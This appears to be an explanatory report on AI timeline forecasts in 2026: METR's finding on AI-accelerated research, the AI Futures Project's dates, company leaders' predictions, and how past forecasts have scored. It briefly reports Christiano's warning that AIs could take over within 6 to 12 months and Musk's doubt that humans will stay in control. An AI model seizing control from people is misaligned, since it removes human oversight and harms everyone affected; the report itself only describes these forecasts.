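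Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Attributing 80% of a doubling in speed to AI, on a multiplicative scale, gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). If the true acceleration is the 1.4 times found with all developers included, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

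An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures of progress had been behind it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
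| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
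| Simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone set off an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

In the last method, the forecasters discard every simulation that doesn't match the present and examine the rest. The remaining simulations tend to be those in which AI is already good at research and automation has a strong effect, so their dates are early. In the median matching simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 equalled that of a median human researcher. The dates become later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

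Most of these methods gave dates within about a year of each other, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and two use what staff say about their own productivity. If those staff exaggerate, or if Anthropic's recent pace is a temporary spurt, several of the dates will be too early. Some of the simple methods are instead biased toward late dates, because they don't allow for automation speeding up progress any further.

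After weighing the results, and assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors expected SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

TED-AI meets at most the lowest standard for superintelligence, that of the best single expert, and falls well short of the project's own definition of ASI. Some commentary nevertheless described the project's forecast as one of superintelligence in 2027. The project's summary of its November forecast gives a probability for TED-AI before 2028 but none for ASI.

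The AI Futures Project took the earlier chance of less than 4% as a sign that its model was wrong and began looking for the reason, but the surprising measurement could also be mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of a large speed-up at 4% should then raise it to only about 14%, while someone who trusted the model less and had started at 30% should raise it to about 63%. How far the METR report should move a forecaster therefore depends on both METR's reliability and how much the forecaster trusted the old model.

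### Objections to the update

In early November, Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed the findings of METR's report, but later that month disputed how much of the acceleration AI had caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce a finished model, but not in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as the trend predicted, its overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this is very likely, because a company whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

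To estimate the effect, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" includes work by both people and AI. Progress becomes 1.46 times as fast when labour alone doubles, 1.37 times as fast when research compute alone doubles, and twice as fast when both double. If the two grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the 80% METR credited to AI gives about 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's true share is below half. The AI-driven speed-up would then be closer to 1.4 times than 1.7.

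The extra computing power is partly an effect of AI too if Anthropic assigned it because AI had made its researchers more productive. That could justify METR's percentage, but it weakens the case for an explosion, because a feedback loop that needs more chips at every turn can't speed up as freely as one that runs on software alone. A company can copy an AI researcher almost at once, but to get more research compute it has to buy chips or take them away from customers and training runs.

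Tadepalli also distrusts the reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But Cotra and Tadepalli had both relied on them in early November to show that help from AI could explain the whole acceleration, with Tadepalli assuming a sevenfold speed-up.

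On reflection, Tadepalli found the implications of that figure absurd. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to give up 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to keep its best models. OpenAI researchers who answered a similar question said they would give up far less, which implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

People might overstate how much AI speeds up their work without meaning to mislead, perhaps because they think of the tasks where it helps most. Tadepalli reviewed the METR report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold gain, but most of Tadepalli's work speeds up much less. The format of the question may also matter, since someone who readily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

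The OpenAI figure also has weaknesses. It comes from a different company, and it compares the latest AI with an older model, so it leaves out whatever the older model was already contributing. That omission is less serious because METR also compared Anthropic's pace with a period when researchers already had help from AI. The true speed-up is probably between 1.3 and 7, a range too wide to show whether AI can explain the acceleration.

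Google DeepMind's recent results are another reason to doubt that AI assistance now largely determines the pace of progress. Its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models scored very well on benchmarks in November, after some observers had stopped considering it a leading developer because its internal models seemed weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI assistance mattered that much, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

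Finally, Tadepalli complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR's report appeared, some readers posted that it made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who treats every sign of acceleration as decisive and explains away every sign of slowing will predict dates that are too early, even if each sign of acceleration is real. The AI Futures Project did move its dates later during 2025, but all of its quarterly updates in 2026 have moved them earlier.

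Four days before Tadepalli's post, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explained the sudden shift differently. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar internal pace for months, and that people who had ignored them were now catching up all at once. By this explanation, the earlier forecasts were mistaken. Mowshowitz still thought some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said that, without an effort to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

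## Dates given by company leaders and individual researchers

The AI Futures Project publishes the inputs it uses to estimate its dates. The heads of AI companies, whom newspapers quote far more often, usually just give a number of years in an interview. To compare their statements, a reader has to count from the day each person spoke and check what they predicted would happen.

### What the company leaders expect

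Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That puts it between late 2028 and late 2029.

He had given later dates earlier in the year. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he expected it in three to five. InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quotes him in June as predicting AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year. Between June and October, the earliest date in his three-to-five-year range moved up by eight months and the latest by twenty.

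澎湃新闻 attributes the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs. In February, Isomorphic reported a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of matching drug molecules to proteins. This is weak evidence about AGI, because the system is as specialised as AlphaFold, and in October the company had not yet tested a drug in people.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept the same date for more than a decade. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he forecast human-level AGI using a log-normal distribution, a curve with an early peak and a long tail. The peak was in 2025 and the mean in 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened first. In a company podcast in December 2025, he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, his term for AI that can do the cognitive things that people typically can.

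Legg had to become more optimistic to keep that date. The probability curve for AGI he described in 2011 has its median in about 2027, with about 40% of the probability falling by the end of 2025. Those years passed without AGI, and ruling them out moves the median to about 2030.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in 2024 as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is slightly below the single-expert standard for superintelligence, which requires virtually all fields. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power, "continue for only a year or two longer". That would mean powerful AI by mid-2027 to mid-2028.

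His forecast is conditional, and he gives no probability for the condition. He points out that more than a decade of evidence supports the laws. But they link AI's abilities to computing power, so a stall in the supply of computing power would delay powerful AI even if the laws continued to hold.

Five months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he had also written that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could take considerably longer. The same estimate given five months later implies a date five months later, but "a year or two" is too rough for the difference to mean much. In the January essay, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. If they never slept, they would do about 9% as much thinking as the rest of humanity.

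Elon Musk uses a higher standard: AI that exceeds the sum of all human intelligence. He told The Economist in July 2026 that this might happen in about five years, or around mid-2031, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary of the same interview, adds that he doubts people will still be in control in ten years.

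The news headline *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) left out "the sum of all" and changed "about" to "within". Readers could easily think Musk meant AI smarter than one person, a far easier milestone. His older forecasts, which give 2030 as the date, also keep circulating. 新浪网's *马斯克当年的预测* (2026) reposted one in September, about six weeks after he gave The Economist a newer date.

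Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The 2028 milestone is similar to Musk's, but Altman's date is two and a half years earlier.

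In July Sam Altman went further and said the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). That can't be true in the mathematical sense, where growth becomes infinite. Used more loosely, the word could describe almost any period of rapid change, so nobody could check the claim.

### What people outside those companies expect

Several independent researchers and writers now give dates at least as early as the company leaders'. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training methods behind ChatGPT, gave three days of talks on the subject in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks progress is about to become very rapid and AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until AI can be made much safer.

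Christiano is warning about the risk of a takeover, which is a different kind of event from reaching a level of ability. Mowshowitz lists several other events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the point when AI research no longer needs people and the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome. An AI could pass either point without being better than people at everything, so a forecaster might reasonably expect both before superintelligence.

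In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two agreed on much more than he had expected, including that either probability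 is high enough to require a serious plan.

Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is more sceptical. He argues that language models won't lead to human-level AI because they learn mostly from text, don't understand the physical world and can't plan well. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He has since founded AMI Labs to build models that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data.

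Part of that argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because systems built on language models have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The part about the physical world has held up better. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and a machine with Hassabis's "all cognitive abilities" would presumably need to understand space and movement well.

Other sceptics mainly doubt that progress will become explosive. Naam argues that the feedback from better AI is too weak, and Tadepalli argues that many fields lack data. Someone could accept both arguments and still expect AI to match a typical office worker by 2030.

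The table sorts the statements roughly from the easiest milestone to the hardest, with Christiano's last because it concerns a different kind of event.

| Milestone | Who | When they said it | Date given | Probability or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does what people typically can | Legg | December 2025 | 2028 | 50% |
| All cognitive abilities of the human mind | Hassabis | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given |
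| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Amodei | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", if scaling laws hold |
| Equal to the best experts in every field | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | None given |
| Better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Same | Erdil | November 2026 | Before 2029 | About 20% |
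| More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Altman | February 2026 | End of 2028 | "Could" |
| More than the sum of human intelligence | Musk | July 2026 | About mid-2031 | None given |
| Full automation | Erdil | November 2026 | 2040 | 50% |
| Takeover by AI | Christiano | November 2026 | May to November 2027 | A risk |

### Comparing dates for the same milestone

Hassabis gives two to three years for AI that can do what a human mind can, and Musk gives five for AI that outdoes all humans combined, so both could be right. Suppose Hassabis's AGI arrives in April 2029, the middle of his window, and the number of copies that AI companies can run then grows tenfold a year. By July 2031 they could run about 180 times as many. Matching humanity's total thinking time would take 5.3 billion copies running at human speed, so the companies would have to start with about 30 million.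 That is fewer than the 50 million geniuses Amodei imagines. However, matching humanity's thinking time is only part of exceeding its intelligence.

Hassabis and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, both expect "AGI" in or soon after 2028, but they define it differently. Legg's minimal AGI is a system as capable as a typical person, much like the median-human definition in the Google DeepMind report he worked on. Hassabis requires every ability the human mind has, and Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which a typical person would presumably fail. If Legg gives the easier milestone only even odds by 2028, his median for the harder one must be later, perhaps by years, which would make Hassabis the more optimistic of the two.

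Forecasters can also disagree less when they are compared on the same milestone. Introducing the debate, Patel says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different milestones. Asked about the same event by the same date, Kokotajlo answered "above 50%" and Erdil "around 20%". They still disagree, but a government would probably want to prepare for the event at either probability.

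### Money and inside knowledge

The usual reason for giving company leaders' dates less weight is that the leaders use them to raise money. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would pay about $76 today for $100 due in two years, but only $25 for $100 due in ten. If a company's value depends on AGI, persuading investors that AGI is two years away instead of ten could triple what they will pay. Isomorphic Labs, whose progress is among the reported reasons for Hassabis's earlier date, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

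Leaders can honestly give dates that are too early. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found a company to build it, and employees and investors who agree are more likely to join them. A chief executive may therefore hear few doubts at work.

But an early date also has drawbacks for a company. It frightens the public, gives governments a reason to intervene and embarrasses the speaker if nothing happens. Amodei uses his forecast to argue for binding rules that would let regulators block the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Critics can answer that a warning about enormous power is also an advertisement, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. They can also point to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as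 fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

The best argument for listening to company leaders is that they see models, test results and plans for new data centres before anyone else does. Anyone who dismissed the companies' descriptions of their own pace as marketing would have learned about the acceleration at Anthropic only from METR's report in November 2026.

This advantage probably applies only to near-term forecasts. Someone who has used a model due for release next spring can make a better guess than an outsider about what AI will do next year. That experience helps less in judging whether AI will master teaching or diplomacy by 2035, which depends on data and methods that don't exist yet. Leaders also see mostly their own company's work. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all know about unreleased models, yet they give different dates and choose different milestones.

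A change in a leader's predicted date is often more informative than the date itself. Hassabis had much the same financial reasons to sound optimistic in June as in October, so those reasons alone don't explain why he changed his date. He may have seen new results, or he may not have wanted to sound slower than his rivals.

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel have less to gain from early dates than company leaders do, yet their forecasts are no more cautious. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and neither Christiano nor Patel runs a company that builds frontier models. If leaders gave early dates mainly to raise money, independent forecasters should expect a much longer wait. These forecasters aren't fully independent, however, because much of the recent evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Skeptics can also have a financial interest. LeCun's company, for example, raises money on the claim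 that language models will not be enough.

Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. It therefore seems reasonable to use their dates but allow for some delay. A fixed adjustment, such as doubling every predicted wait, would be hard to justify for milestones several years away.

### What a bare year can tell a reader

Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months. The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction.

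Benaich normally scores the report's predictions strictly. Of the ten from the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. If a prediction had several conditions, he required all of them to be met. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would already have counted it as correct in September 2026, when he said of the company's newest model, "I think we're there". In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), Brockman leaves it to readers to decide whether the model qualifies as AGI. Under the LEAP panel's definition, the median expert would expect AGI decades after 2027.

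A bare year still suggests whether the speaker thinks the event is close enough to plan for or far enough away to ignore. If the same person gives a different date for the same term a year later, the change also shows which way their opinion is moving, unless they have redefined the term.

A single date doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. "AGI 2027" could come from someone who is 90% sure of that year, or from someone who gives it a 20% chance and every other year less. A hospital deciding whether to train radiologists for thirty-year careers would need to know which, because in the second case there is an 80% chance that AGI comes in some other year or never. The hospital would also need to know whether AGI, as the forecaster defines it, could read scans reliably, and whether the date is for when the technology will exist or when it will be in use.

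In May 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029. In reply, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, using his own five-task test to decide the winner. Musk did not take the bet.

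## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, machines still could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Simon had also been too optimistic in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

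In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. More than a third of the 95 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which seemed to show that expertise didn't help.

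The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people arrived at their predictions, where "expert authority" was a possible entry. They accepted the correction. Some people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, had counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. When AI Impacts sorted forecasters by their field, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That doesn't show which group was more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

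Failures like Simon's are also weaker evidence of over-optimism than they seem, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. A forecast of AGI by 1985 could be proven wrong in 1985, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2100 is too late.

### Researchers' forecasts of single tasks

Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked sooner. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022 with events up to June 2023. Both surveys asked when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. The 2016 respondents did well. Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six, and they correctly predicted that AI would write a good school history essay in 2023.

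The 2022 respondents, most of them new, did much worse on the same questions. AI managed nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT managed five of the tasks three months after the survey ended, although the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. The respondents also expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

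Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for "hard but not impossible" and give the same number whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast date moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, as expected if forecasters kept to the same date, and the six-year shift expected if they kept giving the same number of years.

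Some forecasting errors have become much larger since 2023. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. In 2022 the median forecast was 2037, but AI was proving such theorems by 2026. The 2016 respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and robots still can't. The order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). The date of AGI depends on the slowest tasks, and researchers could barely predict which those would be.

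### Benchmarks and revenue since 2025

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | LEAP experts in 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
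| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | LEAP experts in late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts in spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of the year | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
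| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A doctoral student might spend several days on one of its problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and that the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

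The programming result is less solid than it looks because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the 33%. A reader commented below it that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight correct solutions if it refers to the same test. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a few lucky solutions could substantially change the size of the error.

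For time horizons, Todd says most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this by April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, so METR's May measurement had passed only the public's median. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' year-end median implies a doubling time of about seven months. The AI Futures Project was then using four to four and a half months, which means the experts expected progress to slow down even after a year of surprises.

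Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other mistake was assuming that scores rise by a fixed number of points. A score that has gone from 2% to 4% may next go to 8% and then 16%, but adding two points each time gives 6% and then 8%.

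### Who did best

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have been sensible to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

The difference between superforecasters and experts is probably small. In LEAP's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between them in 69% of forecasts. The institute also scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, some of them about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. On the time-horizon question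 in the table, superforecasters were slightly closer to the outcome than experts.

People who follow AI closely were better at forecasting benchmark scores. At the start of 2025, 421 of them, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted the scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
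|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

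Scoring forecasts before they fall due can make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A forecast for 2030 can already be proved too low, as the one for FrontierMath was, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. For example, LEAP's experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by then, and even if that is far too high, nobody can show it yet. The AI Digest questions give a fairer sample because they all fell due together, and the errors on them went in both directions.

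### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years before 2054, the median date for a result of that rank in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. LEAP's panel was closer, but it answered later and was asked an easier question, which also counted substantial help with a solution. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A single success doesn't prove that the 10% was unreasonable, but it is evidence for the experts who gave higher odds. A quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter no more than 10%. A reader who had trusted a 50% forecaster and a 10% forecaster equally should now trust the first five times as much, at least about mathematics.

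Many optimistic experts cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. That period ended in July 2026, two months before a rival solved the problem. Pessimists argued that AI could apply known techniques but not develop new concepts, or that only a new kind of architecture could do such work. Others noted that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The waiting period affects when the prize can be awarded, so the proof doesn't refute that last point.

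### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of US radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage, which following Hinton's advice would have made worse. These figures measure employment, so they can't show whether he was wrong about what the software could do.

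Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen by any ordinary reading, since even the best AI agents failed at almost every project in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. In the same post, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, Musk put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. In July 2026 his estimate was about five years, or around 2031, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about 2030.

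Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was wrong mainly about timing. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably not true even at Anthropic, his own company. In May 2026 Anthropic put the AI-written share of its merged code at 80%, and in an October securities filing it reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. If those two measures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between eight and twelve months after the end of Amodei's three-to-six-month window.

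That fits Todd's rule of six to eighteen months, but only for Anthropic, which is presumably far ahead of a typical bank or hospital. Amodei could also have meant all software. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written on the forecast's first anniversary, was meant to mock the forecast but concludes that it was merely too facile.

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had graded five predictions and found one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the ledger selects highly publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also grades both Amodei's and Hinton's predictions as misses, although Amodei's came true at Anthropic within about a year of its deadline.

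### The pace of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast events were following the detailed scenario in *AI 2027*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they thought that was a worse guide.

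By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. Part of the change arose because they had dropped some older predictions. AI's speedup of programmers' work was well behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. Revenue was ahead of schedule. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

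*AI 2027* covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI is superintelligent. At 90% of that pace, the same events would take about 37 months and end in spring 2028. At 70%, they would take 47 months and end in early 2029. Kokotajlo's own median was later than the scenario from the start, so he roughly expected progress to be somewhat slower. But the scenario's first 16 months were mostly about better products and coding tools, so being nearly on schedule for those is weak evidence about the later part, in which AI takes over research and progress speeds up dramatically.

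### Whether the errors justify an earlier date for AGI

Recent forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks were mostly too slow, but how far to correct forecasts of AGI depends on which past error a reader chooses. LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median for AGI, assuming it comes this century, which was 24 years away. On FrontierMath, they expected to wait about five years for a score that AI beat in little more than one. Cutting the wait for AGI to a quarter would move 2050 to 2032. In 2016, researchers expected a five-year wait for robots that fold laundry, and it has now lasted more than ten. Doubling the wait for AGI would move 2050 to 2074. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so laundry is a poor guide to it, but a mathematics test is not much better because the definition includes the work of managers and diplomats.

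The recent misses are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Navier–Stokes proof all involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the same training methods improved results on all of them. Someone who underestimated those methods would have been wrong on all four, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to four. They also concern the kind of work where AI was most likely to do well.

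The accuracy of benchmark forecasts so far doesn't show whether people who expect AGI early or those who expect it late are right. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and the rest expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two halves forecast the 2025 benchmark results about equally well, with those who gave later dates doing very slightly better. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much a high score means. RE-Bench, for example, has tidy tasks and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

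AI's economic effects could reveal abilities that benchmarks miss, but so far they have been small. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that found little effect on overall employment, and one suggesting that AI may have sharply reduced entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to it. AI revenue has grown much faster than expected, but at $100 billion it is about a thousandth of the size of the world economy. These small effects do not rule out AGI in 2030, because employers can take years to adopt a technology. But they do mean that forecasters have hardly been tested on predicting when AI will do the broad, paid work that many definitions of AGI require.

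Forecasts of AGI itself have changed repeatedly, and it is too early to judge their accuracy. Alexander says the Metaculus date for weak AGI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose by about 15 years, and then fell again in 2022. A 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, based on the computing power needed to match a human brain, gave 2052, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040. At least some of these dates must be wrong by a decade or more, but nobody can say which.

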